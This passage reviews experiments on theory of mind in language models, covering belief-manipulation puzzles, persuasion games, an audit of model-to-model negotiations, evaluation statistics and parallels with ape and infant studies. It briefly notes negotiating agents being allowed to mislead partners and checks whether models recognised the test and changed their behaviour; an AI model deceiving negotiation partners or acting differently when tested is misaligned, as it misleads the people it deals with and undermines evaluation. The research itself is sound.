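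In their second task, scheduling meetings for people with outdated information, beliefs rarely changed the best plan. Claude Opus 5.5 worked out people's beliefs about the calendars correctly in all 455 cases but found the best plan in only 309. In a larger set of 485 cases, a planner that used the true calendars and ignored everyone's beliefs would have found the best plan in 466. In the 19 cases where beliefs did matter, Gemini found the best plan every time, and Claude and GPT-6.1 Sol each found it 10 times. Slater and colleagues' false goals avoid this problem because the player cannot achieve them while the character knows the truth.

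### What the player has to understand

To achieve a false goal reliably, a player needs some model of how beliefs form, which must at least include that Olivia won't know about a move she doesn't see. But to create a single first-order false belief, the player only has to show the character one state of affairs, send her away and then change it. The story of Sally and the marble follows the same routine, and it probably appears many times in language models' training data. A model could therefore achieve the simplest goals by something like the habit that Ho and colleagues describe. Combined goals are better evidence of planning, since a routine that works for one character can spoil the result for another. GPT-5 still achieved between 60 and 70% of the false goals of size three.

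The player also never has to find out what anyone believes, because the characters start together and everything they learn afterwards follows from the player's own moves. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows how much having to find out can matter. In its game, a persuader has to get a target to choose one of three policies by revealing some facts and withholding others. The target is a program that answers questions honestly and chooses the policy that best fits its values and the facts it has learned.

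When OpenAI's o3 could see what the target knew and valued, it succeeded in 65% of games, compared with 22% for people. When it had to ask for this information, it succeeded in 6%, compared with 29% for people. It asked fewer questions than people and revealed about twice as many facts. OpenAI's o1-preview had shown the same pattern in an earlier version of the game. Slater and colleagues' task tests only whether a player can use a state of mind it already knows.

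Moore and colleagues also had people play the target instead of the program. The model o3 wasn't shown what these people knew and valued, but it persuaded them in 51% of games. The same messages would have persuaded the program in only 2%. Rhetoric and cooperative listeners can evidently make up for a poor understanding of what the other person thinks. Neither can help in Slater and colleagues' world, where a character's beliefs change only through what she observes.

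That strictness makes success easier to interpret, but it also removes much of what makes influencing people difficult. The characters go wherever the player sends them and never act on their new beliefs. Olivia, for example, never goes looking for her laptop, so the player doesn't have to predict what she will do.

The goal also specifies which beliefs matter, so the player doesn't have to decide whether the situation calls for thinking about minds, which is the first of Wagner and colleagues' two steps. Slater and colleagues saw no sign that models recognised the test and changed their behaviour, but their results can't show whether a model would consider Olivia's beliefs if nobody mentioned them.

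An experimenter could test this by letting Olivia act on her beliefs. At the end of the scene, she would go to where she thinks her laptop is, and the player's only instructions would be to help her find it quickly and to use as few moves as possible. In one version, she would have seen someone move the laptop to the reception. In the other, she would have been in the cafeteria and would still think it was in the break room. The player should send her to the reception only in the second version. D would be the difference between the two versions in how often the player sends her there.

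## Negotiations in which each side's preferences are hidden

Unlike the player in Slater and colleagues' task, a negotiator has to use offers and remarks that may be guarded or misleading to work out what the other side wants. These hidden preferences are desires rather than beliefs about the world, but theory of mind covers both.

An experiment from September 2026 audited 160 negotiations between language models. The researchers generated 40 scenarios, each with five issues to settle. Each agent had a table of the points it would earn for every option. Each issue had a different weight in the table, and the weights added up to 100. Agents from two model families exchanged messages and offers without seeing each other's tables. The researchers had both tables, so they knew exactly what each agent wanted and could compute the best possible deals.

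### What counts as a good deal

In this made-up example, a tenant and a landlord have only the rent and the move-in date to settle. Each cell gives the tenant's points first and the landlord's second.

| Move-in date | Low rent | Middle rent | High rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | 100, 40 | 70, 70 | 40, 100 |
| July | 80, 20 | 50, 50 | 20, 80 |
| August | 60, 0 | 30, 30 | 0, 60 |

The move-in date is a compatible issue, meaning that both sides want the same option, which here is June. At the middle rent, a June move gives each side 70 points and a July move gives each side 50. The July deal looks like a fair compromise because both sides score the same, but a pair that settles on it has missed their shared preference and lost 40 of the 140 points available, or 29%. A deal is on the Pareto frontier if no other deal gives one side more without giving the other less. The three June deals are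 on the frontier and the other six are not.

Changing the rent only moves points from one side to the other. *From Chats to Markets* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) notes that price in general cancels out when the two sides' payoffs are added, so only the other terms can increase the total. When there are more issues to negotiate, both sides can also gain by trading concessions. If the tenant cares most about a parking space and the landlord about the length of the lease, the tenant can give way on the lease and the landlord on the parking space.

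### The deals the agents reached

The agents reached a deal in 154 of 160 negotiations (96.2%). Only one of those deals (0.7%) was on the frontier. On average, the deals left 20.5% of the available joint value unclaimed, and 76.6% of them missed the compatible issue.

The researchers compared the agents' deals with packages drawn at random from all those that both sides would accept. The random packages were on the frontier as often as the agents' deals and captured the compatible issue as often. The researchers do not report the same for joint value, so the agents may have beaten chance on that measure. Agreement rates can't be compared this way, because both sides would accept any of the random packages. But every scenario had at least one package that both sides would accept, which makes the agents' high rate of agreement less impressive.

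The missed compatible issue is the most damaging of these results. The frontier is a very strict standard, because a slightly wrong choice on one of the five issues can take a deal off it. If each issue had five options, there would be 3,125 possible packages, and probably few would be on the frontier. The compatible issue requires only one right choice, which neither side has any reason to resist. An agent choosing at random would miss it 75% of the time with four options and 80% with five.

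None of this shows in the conversations, where the agents were polite, responsive and willing to compromise. Someone who reads that a tenant and a landlord compromised on July can't tell that both wanted June, and neither could a language model asked to rate the conversation for realism, because the points tables are not in the text. Fluent transcripts are therefore weak evidence that agents understand one another. Liu, Gu and colleagues also found fluent dialogue and frequent agreement in simulated shopping, but their best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored only 42.3 out of 100 on a measure that rewards joint value and speed.

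People also miss compatible issues, where both sides want the same outcome. *Social perception in negotiation* (Thompson and Hastie, 1990) found that most negotiators start out expecting the other side's interests to be completely opposed to their own, and that a substantial number never notice an interest they fully share. Missing a compatible issue is therefore a sign of poor negotiation, but not of a failure peculiar to language models.

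Some models also negotiate much better than others. In *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), copies of the same model negotiated a job offer with each other. Pairs of GPT-5 agents captured 96.0% of the largest possible joint gain, compared with 87.4% for 23 pairs of business students, 80.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 75.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. These figures measure the gain over walking away, so we can't compare them directly with the 20.5% loss in the audit, but they make it unlikely that such losses are typical of all language models.

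### Changing one factor in a frozen transcript

To find out what the agents had understood, the researchers questioned a model about the fixed transcript of each negotiation. For each question, or probe, the model received the list of issues, the transcript and a private points table of its own. It had to name the partner's top priority, rank all five issues, and estimate the partner's walk-away value, the score below which the partner would refuse a deal. The researchers ran 2,880 probes, or 18 per negotiation, and changed one factor at a time.

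This reverses the logic of D. A frozen transcript keeps the evidence about the partner fixed, so a good reader's answer should not change.

The reader's own points table had the largest effect. Here the prompt described the reader as an outsider with its own stake in deals of this kind. The reader named the partner's top priority correctly 66.6% of the time when its own preferences resembled the partner's, and 51.6% of the time when they were opposed. Both figures are well above the 20% expected from random guessing among five issues, so the reader learned something from the transcript.

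The partner's manner mattered less. The researchers had the partner's messages rewritten in an assertive or an accommodating tone, while the program reproduced every offer exactly. Accuracy was 52.5% with the assertive version and 47.2% with the accommodating one, a difference of 5.3 points (95% interval 1.9 to 9.1). Describing the partner as senior or junior changed accuracy by 0.0 points (−2.8 to 2.8), but the senior label raised the estimate of the partner's walk-away value by 1.1 points, which made the estimate less accurate by almost the same amount.

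We can see why a perfect reader would ignore its own table by writing k for the partner's top priority, t for the transcript and r for the reader's table. By Bayes' rule,

P(k | t, r) ∝ P(t | k, r) × P(k | r).

The reader received its table after the negotiation ended, so r could not have influenced what anyone said, and the first factor is just P(t | k). If the reader's wishes also give no information about the partner's, the second factor is P(k). Neither factor then depends on the table, so the reader should give the same answer whichever table it holds. Random variation between runs would not explain the drop either, because it would not consistently favour the reader who resembles the partner.

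The researchers call this egocentric projection, meaning that the reader attributes its own priorities to someone else. It is a form of what Quesque and Rossetti call merging, applied to preferences instead of knowledge.

### Is it reasonable to start from oneself?

One reply is that the second condition is false, because our own preferences are usually some evidence of other people's. If a transcript contains little evidence, a reader that starts from its own priorities may be making a sensible first guess. Krueger and Clement (1994), in *The Truly False Consensus Effect*, trace this defence to the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that even a sample of one should have a substantial effect on an estimate.

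Suppose we don't know what share of people like a film, and treat every share from 0 to 100% as equally likely. Our best estimate is then 67% if we like it ourselves and 33% if we don't. This 33-point gap is rational, but it should shrink quickly as we learn what others think. After hearing that 20 randomly chosen people all like the film, we should estimate about 96% if we like it too and 91% if we don't.

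People don't adjust this much. Krueger and Clement found that participants gave too much weight to their own responses even when they had unanimous information from 20 others. In another experiment, warning participants about the bias, showing them the right answer after each estimate, or doing both did not remove it.

Projection can still help people learn what others prefer. Tarantola, Kumaran and colleagues (2017), in *Prior preferences beneficially influence social and non-social learning*, asked 31 people to learn which snacks another person had chosen. Participants made more errors when that person's taste differed from their own, even after 20 rounds of feedback on each pair of snacks, by which point they had stopped improving. Yet simulated learners influenced by their own preferences did better on average than those that were not. About 70% of people choose the same snack from a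 typical pair, so one's own taste is a useful guide to another person's.

In the negotiation scenarios, the researchers required the two sides to have different top priorities, so a negotiator who assumed that its partner shared its own would always be wrong. An agent that didn't know this rule could still reasonably make the assumption at first. But negotiators often have something to trade precisely because they want different things, which makes the assumption a poor habit in negotiation.

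The 15-point drop does not measure how strong the habit is, because the reader has to name a single top priority however slightly it leans toward one. In 15% of cases, for example, the transcript might leave the reader undecided between two issues, so that it picks the one it values more itself. If that choice is always right for a reader who resembles the partner and always wrong for one with opposed preferences, a very slight leaning could produce the whole drop. Choosing at random between the two issues in those cases would give the same average accuracy, about 59%.

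We could test whether the reader's own preferences act as a tie-breaker or a stubborn bias by adding a sentence to each transcript in which the partner plainly and truthfully states its top priority. A reader that used its own preferences only as a first guess would then stop relying on them, and its accuracy would be the same in both tables. If a clear gap remained, the tie-breaker reply would fail. Until someone runs this test, the audit is good evidence that the reader used its own preferences, but weaker evidence that doing so was unreasonable.

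Either way, the effect is a problem for test designers because a model will seem to understand a partner with similar preferences better than one with different preferences, even if its inferences about the first are no better. The researchers therefore recommend reporting accuracy separately for pairs with similar and opposed preferences.

### Predicting what the partner believes

The researchers also asked the agents a second-order question: what does your partner think your top priority is? The answer matched the partner's reported belief 72.5% of the time, although that belief was correct only 51.2% of the time. They conclude that the agents track the conversation much better than they track the private preferences behind it.

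The result is harder to interpret because the same answers matched the agent's own true top priority 68.8% of the time, which is not significantly different from 72.5%. An agent might therefore often answer with what it really wants, assuming that its partner has noticed.

We can work out roughly how often this happened, provided all three percentages describe the same cases. Let x be the percentage of cases in which the prediction, the partner's belief and the truth all agree. The prediction then matches only the partner's belief in 72.5 − x percent of cases and only the truth in 68.8 − x percent. Both kinds of case can occur only when the partner is wrong, which is 48.8% of the time, so

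(72.5 − x) + (68.8 − x) ≤ 48.8.

This means x is at least 46.25, and it can't exceed 51.2, the percentage of cases in which the partner is right.

| Partner's belief about the agent | Agent predicts that belief | Agent names its own true priority instead |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 90–100% | Not possible, since the two are the same |
| Wrong | 44–54% | 36–46% |

When the partner was mistaken, the agent predicted the mistake only about half the time. That is much better than guessing among five issues, and it resembles success on a false-belief task. But the high overall figure comes largely from cases where the partner was right, and in those an agent could succeed just by naming its own priority.

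Even the successes in the second row may not require much thought about the partner. One model answered all the probes, so the "partner's belief" was that model's own reading of the transcript from the partner's side. If the transcript made the wrong issue look important, the model could easily make the same mistake for both sides, which would count as a correct prediction. Having a different model answer for the partner would show how much of the agreement comes from using the same model for both.

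The contrast between 72.5% and 51.2% is also less informative than it seems, because the two questions differ in difficulty. The partner formed its belief from the conversation, so the conversation is the right evidence for predicting that belief. The true priorities are in a table that the partner never saw, and its counterpart may have had good reason to conceal them, since negotiators who disclose their interests risk exploitation (*LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, 2026). We don't know how accurately an ideal reader could recover the priorities from these transcripts, so we can't say how far 51.2% is below the best achievable accuracy.

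### From reported preferences to offers

The audit provides weak evidence that the deals were poor because the agents misread each other. The probes came after the negotiations, when nothing depended on the answers, and the single model that answered them may not have read the transcripts as each negotiator had.

A model's verbal answers may also understate the information it has when it acts, and it may still not use that information well. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, trained simple classifiers to read facts such as an opponent's strategy or hidden card from the internal activity of three open models. In four of five comparisons, the classifiers were more accurate than the models' own answers. In repeated two-player games, a program that chose the best move given the decoded strategy would have earned more than the model in about 95% of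 games.

The audit found little connection between how accurately negotiators modeled their partners and how good their deals were. In the half of negotiations with more accurate partner models, deals lost 20.0% of the joint value, compared with 21.3% in the other half. They captured the compatible issue 26.7% of the time (24 of 90 deals), compared with 18.8% (12 of 64). The difference of about 8 points has a 95% interval of roughly −5 to 21, so the data are consistent with either a useful benefit or none.

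Projection also does not readily explain why the two sides missed the compatible issue. A tenant who assumed that the landlord also wanted June would have proposed June and got it. The probes measured whether the reader projected which issues mattered most, not which options it preferred. Projecting importance could make trades harder to find, because two sides that seem to care most about the same issue have little to exchange, but it gives neither a reason to avoid an option both want.

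The researchers suggest varying how much agents know about each other before they negotiate. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had already done something similar in simulated car sales with ten terms, giving some agents a ranked summary of the other side's priorities. The model, Qwen3-235B, usually described those priorities correctly in its written reasoning but often made concessions without getting anything valuable in return. When only the seller had the summary, the buyer's average score rose by 0.069 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the seller's fell by 0.044.

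Knowing each other's priorities did make deals more efficient. When both sides had the summaries, the average distance from the frontier fell by more than a third, from 0.084 to 0.053, although this average excludes failed negotiations, which rose from 5% to 13%. Some of the remaining distance may be because the summaries gave rankings and not exact weights. But the final price also followed the first price anyone mentioned much more closely than it followed how much either side cared about price, which suggests that the agents adjusted an opening offer instead of searching for a good package.

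Instructing the agents to state, before each offer, what they would give and what they wanted in return did not help. The distance was 0.058 with this instruction and 0.053 without it. Cosentino and colleagues conclude that the agents could describe a single trade but not plan a series of them.

Poor planning could explain much of the loss in the audit too. Even with full information, an agent has to compare many packages and add up points correctly. Zhu and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 calculated its payoffs correctly only 5.4% of the time, compared with 100% for GPT-5.2. They also gave models modules for tracking the negotiation and planning the next round, which raised Claude Opus 4.5 from 80.0% to 90.3% of the possible joint gain. One module also prompted the model to infer the partner's preferences, so better planning may not account for all of the improvement. People, too, sometimes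 accept a worse deal even when they know their interests are compatible, according to *Lose-lose agreements in interdependent decision making* (Thompson and Hrebec, 1996), a review of 32 experiments.

Other work suggests that understanding the partner does matter when it includes predicting what the partner will do. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) found that a small model could often identify what its counterpart wanted but was much worse at anticipating its next action. For example, a tenant who knows that the landlord wants a long lease still has to judge how much rent the landlord would give up to get one. Training on both identifying what the counterpart wants and predicting its actions led to stronger negotiation.

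## Why the experiments disagree

The results range from near-total failure to scores above those of people. GPT-5 was better than people at creating false beliefs in the world built by Slater and colleagues, but teams of models, several of them newer than GPT-5, usually failed in the simulated house of Juneja and colleagues. *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) reports that models both failed and succeeded in the team game, depending largely on whether they could reason in writing. The table compares these three studies with the two that used Concordia and with *Mind or Message?*, the negotiation audit by Li, Chen and colleagues (2026).

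| Study | Who runs the world | Do the others act? | Where the hidden state is stored | What counts as an action | Main controls | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lombardi and Lenci | Model-written game master | Once each | Each character's memory | One of four listed actions | Five versions of each scene | GPT-4o-mini | Low accuracy throughout |
| Ackerman | Fixed script | No | Implied by who was in the room | Ask, tell or pass | List of beliefs, belief questions, longer scenes, ten people | 28 models, from May 2024 on | Mostly poor without reasoning, best models near-perfect with it |
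| Cross and colleagues | Concordia, with code tracking money | Yes, except a scripted Helper | No fixed belief; personas in prompts | Giving, returning or taking away money | Components removed, published human data | GPT-4o | Some human patterns reproduced |
| Juneja and colleagues | 3D house simulator | Yes | Private facts and a formal goal | Moves and messages | Facts revealed during task selection, belief questions | Seven models, 2025 to early 2026 | 18.7% success on standard tasks, 5.2% on hard ones |
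| Slater and colleagues | Program | No, they go where the player sends them | The program's record of beliefs | Moving people and objects | True-belief goals, matching questions, 40 people | Six models, 2024 and 2025 | GPT-5 above people, small older models near zero |
| Li and colleagues | Program with a fixed protocol | Yes | Private points tables | Messages and offers | Random acceptable deals, frozen transcripts | Two unnamed families | Nearly always a deal, almost never an efficient one |

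These tasks differ in so many ways that a gap between two rows can suggest an explanation but can't establish it. Comparisons within a single study are better evidence, because the task stays the same.

### Newer models and written reasoning

Slater and colleagues gave every model the same goals, and scores on false goals ranged from zero for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 79.5% for GPT-5. The comparison can't show whether newer models do better because they are newer or because they are larger, since both of the older models come from Anthropic's line of small, cheap models. Age also can't explain why Claude Opus 4.1 scored 43 points lower than GPT-5, since the versions tested are dated 5 and 7 August 2025.

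A newer model in one study sometimes does worse than an older model in another. An old model may well be part of the reason for the poor results in Concordia, since GPT-4o-mini was also at chance in Ackerman's game, where GPT-5.2-chat nearly always distinguished true from false beliefs. But an old model can't be the reason the household teams failed. GPT-5.4, which is newer than GPT-5, succeeded in only 17.5% of attempts at the standard household tasks and 3.3% at the hard ones.

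Written reasoning has the best support of the possible causes, because Ackerman tested models on the same scenarios with and without it. When they could reason, even older models did well at tracking what other players knew, and the gain was largest where the right move was to say nothing. The models that did badly in his game had to answer without writing any reasoning first, while those tested by Slater and colleagues could write up to 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words) of it before each step. This difference makes the two sets of results much easier to reconcile. The listener in Lombardi and Lenci's Concordia experiment apparently had to answer without reasoning too, but they report no version with reasoning, so for their experiment this explanation rests on a comparison across studies.

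However, reasoning doesn't guarantee success. OpenAI's o3, which reasons before it answers, succeeded in only 5.0% of attempts at the hard household tasks. In Ackerman's game, irrelevant events affected models that reasoned but had no consistent effect on models that answered at once. He suggests that the extra description gives reasoning models more chances to confuse themselves, and a long household task offers many such chances.

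### Longer tasks, harder tasks and stricter scores

Slater and colleagues compared small and large goals within one study. GPT-5 achieved about 80% of false goals with one to three parts, but only 58% of those with four or five. Longer plans are therefore harder even when nobody else acts, probably in part because each extra step is another chance to fail. None of the six studies measured the same decision about a partner's belief both alone and inside a long task with active partners, so the effect of coordination itself is still unknown.

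Another comparison within one study tests the effect of choosing difficult tasks. Average success was nearly three quarters lower on the hard household tasks than on the standard ones, and the only planned difference was the generator's examples. The standard tasks also drew heavily on failures, so this comparison probably understates the effect.

Selection may also explain the gap between the household tasks and the false-belief goals, but this is less certain. Sclar and colleagues, whose program Slater and colleagues adapted, searched for stories that were difficult for models, and GPT-4o's accuracy was as low as 9% on some of them. Slater and colleagues did no such search, and their four newer models passed the question version of 77 to 84% of false goals. They mention both the search and the newer models as possible reasons for the difference, but their data can't separate the two.

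The choice of score then makes the gap look larger. In the same runs of the standard household tasks, Gemini-Pro succeeded in 39.2% of single attempts, solved 62.5% of tasks at least once in three attempts, and solved 12.5% all three times. Slater and colleagues allowed one attempt per goal, so 39.2% is the figure to compare with theirs. If GPT-5 had to achieve each false goal three times in a row, its 79.5% would fall to about 50%, assuming its attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed.

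The negotiation results also look less bad when compared with random deals. The agents' deals lost 20.5% of the joint value, while random deals that both sides would accept lose 24.1%. When Li and colleagues compared each deal with random deals from the same scenario, the agents did better by 3.7 points (95% interval 2.4 to 5.1). But the agents did no better than chance at finding the issue on which both sides agreed. Deception doesn't explain much of the loss. Deals lost 19.5% when agents were told to be honest and 21.6% when they were allowed to mislead, and the interval for that difference includes zero.

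### Errors by the simulator

Simulator mistakes explain less of the disagreement than we might expect. The game master in Concordia lost information, but only after the listener had made the choice that Lombardi and Lenci scored. Ackerman's script and Slater and colleagues' program involve no model that could lose track of an event or reveal a secret. Li and colleagues report no protocol failures in their negotiations.

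The simulated house is a more likely source of trouble. Calibration removed many unsolvable tasks, but a very difficult task may still pass with one lucky success. Without each model's full-information score, we can't tell how many failures were unrelated to what anyone knew.

None of the six studies ran the same task with two different game master models, so they provide no estimate of how much the choice of game master changes the result in Concordia.

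Reasoning and differences between models probably explain most of the conflict between the failures Ackerman reports and GPT-5's success. The household failures need a different explanation, most likely some combination of long tasks and selection, but nobody has measured how much each contributes.

### What a sound test needs

Most of these explanations remain open because a study lacked a comparison that would have ruled them out. The most important comparison is between paired scenes that differ only in what the other agent believes. A model with a fixed habit, such as telling everyone everything, can act correctly in one scene of a pair but not in both.

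If a model fails, a full-information control and a question about the belief in the same scene help locate the step that went wrong. People should do the task too, because most people might not choose the action the experimenter expects.

The experimenter should also log everything each agent receives, since a leaked or missing fact can change which action is right. If a language model runs the simulated world, the experimenter should repeat the test with a different model, in case the first one's wording gave the answer away.

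| Requirement | Lombardi and Lenci | Ackerman | Cross and colleagues | Juneja and colleagues | Slater and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched pairs | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | No | No |
| Full-information control | No | Yes | No | Partly | Nothing is hidden | No |
| Question on the same item | No | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Human comparison | No | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | No |
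| Checked log | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Second game master model | No | Not needed | No | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |

No study fully met the requirement for matched pairs. Lombardi and Lenci varied the speaker's knowledge in Tasks 4 and 5 but reported only accuracy, from which D can't be calculated. Ackerman balanced true and false beliefs, but his scenes also differed in other events. Cross and colleagues varied whether the Chooser would learn about the punishment, but only for agents with a theory-of-mind component.

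The experiments received partial marks for questions for different reasons. Ackerman asked what the teammate believed was in the container, but scored the answers only where the belief was false. Slater and colleagues asked about a different story with the same ending, and Li and colleagues had one model answer for every negotiator. For the human comparison, Ackerman recruited ten participants through Slack channels about AI alignment. He uses their results only to show that the scenarios are clear and the tasks possible.

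A control can also go wrong. When Ackerman gave weaker models a list of each player's beliefs, Qwen3-Next-80B fell from 40% correct to zero on true versus false beliefs. He suspects the model mistook the list for an answer key, even though it answered a simple question about the facts almost perfectly. An experimenter who looked only at the zero score might conclude that the model couldn't use a stated belief.

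The same control can show that a failure mostly has another cause. On the choice of when to lie to an opponent, Ackerman's more capable models averaged 14.8% without reasoning and only 28.6% with the list, so working out what the opponent believed was probably not their main difficulty.

### How much forty items can show

Even a well-designed test can mislead us if it is too small. Suppose a model chooses correctly in 24 of 40 scenes, or 60%. The usual margin of error for a 95% interval is

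1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 40) ≈ 0.15,

or about 15 percentage points in either direction. The model's true rate could easily be anywhere from 45 to 75%.

Lombardi and Lenci may have had only five scenes per category of remark. For three correct out of five, the same formula gives an interval from 17 to 103%, even though a score can't exceed 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against this formula for tests with fewer than a few hundred items and recommends more reliable methods. The Wilson interval, which Ackerman uses, gives 23 to 88% for three out of five, a range that includes almost every result an experimenter might care about.

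With so few scenes, luck can also produce high scores. A listener that guesses among four actions will get at least three out of five right about 10% of the time. Five tasks and eight categories make 40 scores, so guessing alone should produce about four scores of 60% or higher.

These calculations assume that the items are independent. When items come in related groups, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which account for the similarity within each group. According to *evalci* (2026), a software library for such calculations, these can be more than three times as large as the standard errors researchers typically report.

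In several of the studies, the observations may not be independent. Ackerman tested each model on true versus false beliefs in 60 runs, using six kinds of scenario, each repeated ten times with different objects and containers. If a model's move depended only on the kind of scenario, the 60 runs would contain no more information than six, and the standard error would be √10 (about 3.2) times as large as for 60 independent runs. In the gossip experiment by Cross and colleagues, the statistical tests treat the 120 agents in each condition as independent, but the agents played in five simulations of 24 and influenced one another.

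Li and colleagues calculate their intervals as if the 160 negotiations were independent, although each of the 40 scenarios was used for four of them. The effect of the reader's own preferences would probably remain clear if the intervals accounted for this, since it was between 13.8 and 17.5 points in all four combinations of model and role. The 5.3-point effect of the partner's tone is less certain, because the lower end of its published interval is only 1.9.

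Matched pairs isolate the belief and also reduce the error. Miller recommends comparing two models question by question rather than by their averages, and the same reasoning applies to two versions of a scene. Suppose the listener mentions the broken handle in 60% of 40 scenes when the speaker doesn't know about it and in 40% when she does. If the answers in the two versions are unrelated, D is 20 points, give or take 21. If every scene that changes does so in the expected direction, the margin falls to 12 points. Only the first result is compatible with no effect.

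### Repeating the broken-window experiment

The repeat suggested earlier for newer models could meet all these requirements with some additions. In its main pair, the speaker is either inside or outside the room when the handle breaks, and D is the difference between these two cases in how often the listener mentions the handle after the speaker's remark.

A second pair would test for the rule "inform anyone who was absent". The speaker is again in or out of the room when the handle breaks, but this time she reads a note about it before she speaks, and the listener sees her read it. She knows about the handle in both versions, so D should be close to zero. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a similar comparison that should show no difference. It also tests whether differences are small enough to count as negligible.

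Ordinary code would track where everyone is and decide who sees what, while the game master would only write the descriptions. The experimenter would run every scene with game masters from two companies, and again with fixed sentences instead of a game master. Before looking at what the listener did, the experimenter would check in the log that the listener received the right events and no statement of what the speaker knows. The experimenter would exclude runs that fail this check and count them separately.

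A separate copy of the listener would answer the question about what the speaker knows. The full-information version would also have two variants, one for each state of the speaker's knowledge. Each human participant would see only one version of any scene, and the models would run both with and without reasoning.

With 200 different scenes, the margin of error for D would be at most about 10 points, as long as a mention in one version doesn't make a mention in the other less likely. Repeating 20 scenes ten times would be much less informative if the model tended to do the same thing each time. The experimenter could decide in advance to call D negligible only if its whole confidence interval lay between −15 and 15 points. Fifteen points is about a third of the difference Trott and Bergen found when people interpreted similar remarks.

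| Pattern of results | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| D is large in the main pair and negligible when the speaker reads the note | The listener's action depends on what the speaker knows |
| D is large in both pairs | The listener responds to the speaker's absence |
| D is negligible, but the model answers the question correctly and D is large with full information | The model can report what the speaker knows but doesn't use it to interpret the remark or choose an action |
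| D is negligible and the model answers the question wrongly, but D is large with full information | The model hasn't worked out what the speaker knows |
| D is negligible even with full information | The model has trouble choosing an action, and the test says little about its theory of mind |
| D is large with only one game master | That game master's wording or mistakes are affecting the result |
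| D is negligible in people | The scenes don't call for different actions, so the models' results are hard to interpret |

Running GPT-4o-mini alongside newer models would also help explain why the original experiment gave such poor results. If GPT-4o-mini failed on these scenes and the newer models succeeded without reasoning, the model's age or size would be enough to explain them. If the newer models succeeded only with reasoning, the result would match Ackerman's. If they failed with and without reasoning while people succeeded, we would have to take Lombardi and Lenci's conclusion much more seriously, because neither an old model nor a lack of reasoning could explain the failure.

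## What success in a simulation does and does not show

If the listener passed a repeat of the broken-window experiment with all these controls, that would show that its choices depend on something closely tied to what the speaker knows. We still wouldn't know whether the model has any general grasp of knowledge and belief, or whether it would act the same way in other situations. Researchers who study apes have argued about the first question for more than twenty-five years.

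### Chimpanzees competing for food

A dominant chimpanzee normally takes any food it can see, so a subordinate does best to go for food the dominant doesn't know about. Brian Hare, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello used this rivalry in experiments. In 2000, with Bryan Agnetta, they put one piece of food in the open and another behind a barrier, where only the subordinate could see it. Subordinates with a short head start preferred the hidden piece. In 2001 the researchers kept the food out of the dominant's sight when the subordinate chose, and varied whether the dominant had watched them put it there. Subordinates went for the food more often when the dominant had not watched.

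The second experiment has much the same form as D, because the main thing that changes is what the other animal has seen. Daniel Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk objected in 2003 that a subordinate could pass by following a rule about behaviour that doesn't mention knowledge, such as "a dominant that was facing the food when it went down will go and get it". Their objection applies beyond this one rule. A chimpanzee cannot observe a mental state, so even one that thinks about what its rival knows has to infer this from something visible, such as which way the rival was facing. An animal that predicts behaviour directly from that visible sign will make the same choices as one that thinks about knowledge, in every version of the experiment.

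The same is true of the listener in the broken-window experiment. The control in which the speaker reads a note excludes the rule "inform anyone who was absent", but not "inform anyone who was absent and hasn't read about it". A longer rule can account for the result of each new control.

One reply is that the rules become implausible as they multiply. The psychologist Andrew Whiten proposed looking for a single inner state that connects many kinds of evidence with many kinds of action. Suppose an animal can use any of four signs to recognize that its rival is ignorant, and this matters for five actions. Separate rules linking each sign to each action require 4 × 5 = 20 connections. An animal that first works out "my rival doesn't know" needs only 4 + 5 = 9. Marta Halina argued in 2015 that Povinelli and Vonk's problem is a common one, since scientists in every field have to choose between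 hypotheses that fit the same data.

The appeal to economy is weaker for a language model, which can store vast numbers of regularities from its training text. Hu and colleagues illustrate the danger with the mirror test, which an animal passes if it sees its reflection and touches a red mark on its own forehead. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it sees a red dot. The robot would pass, but we would not learn from this whether it recognises itself or how a child passes.

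People use shortcuts too, so a model that uses one may still be doing something more. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, compared 41 open models with 613 people on passages in which a character either saw or missed an object being moved. People were more likely to name the old location after "John thinks" than after "John looks for", and the effect was about as large in the typical model. But people's answers also depended on what John had seen, more strongly than any model's did. Only 14 of the models gave answers that clearly depended on it, and the best model reached 74.5% accuracy, compared with 82.7% for people. The study left out the leading commercial models, which might well do better.

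### A goggles test for a language model

Cecilia Heyes proposed an experiment in 1998 that avoids the problem. A chimpanzee tries on two pairs of goggles with different colours. It can see through only one pair, and nobody can tell which from the outside. It then meets people wearing the goggles. It has never watched anyone act in them, so it has no rule about how their wearers behave. If it acts as if only the person in the see-through pair can see, it is probably drawing on its own experience of seeing and not seeing.

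Later experiments used the same idea. In 2011 Atsushi Senju and colleagues gave 18-month-old children either an ordinary blindfold or a trick one they could see through. The children then watched a blindfolded adult while a puppet took away a toy. Only the children who had worn the ordinary blindfold looked towards the place where the adult would wrongly expect the toy to be. In 2019 Fumihiro Kano and colleagues found a similar difference in great apes, using a barrier that looked opaque from a distance but that some of the apes had learned they could see through. Both studies relied on where the subjects looked, a measure that has proved unreliable in some other experiments with infants.

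Giving a simulated Alice a blindfold would not be an equivalent test, because blindfolds appear many times in her model's training text, so the experimenter would have to invent an obstacle. Suppose characters in the flat sometimes wear a coloured wristband. While someone wears a grey band, the program sends them no observations of silent events. A white band has no effect, and no text explains either band. Alice wears each one for a while. After wearing the grey band, she finds that the lamp has moved although she never left the room.

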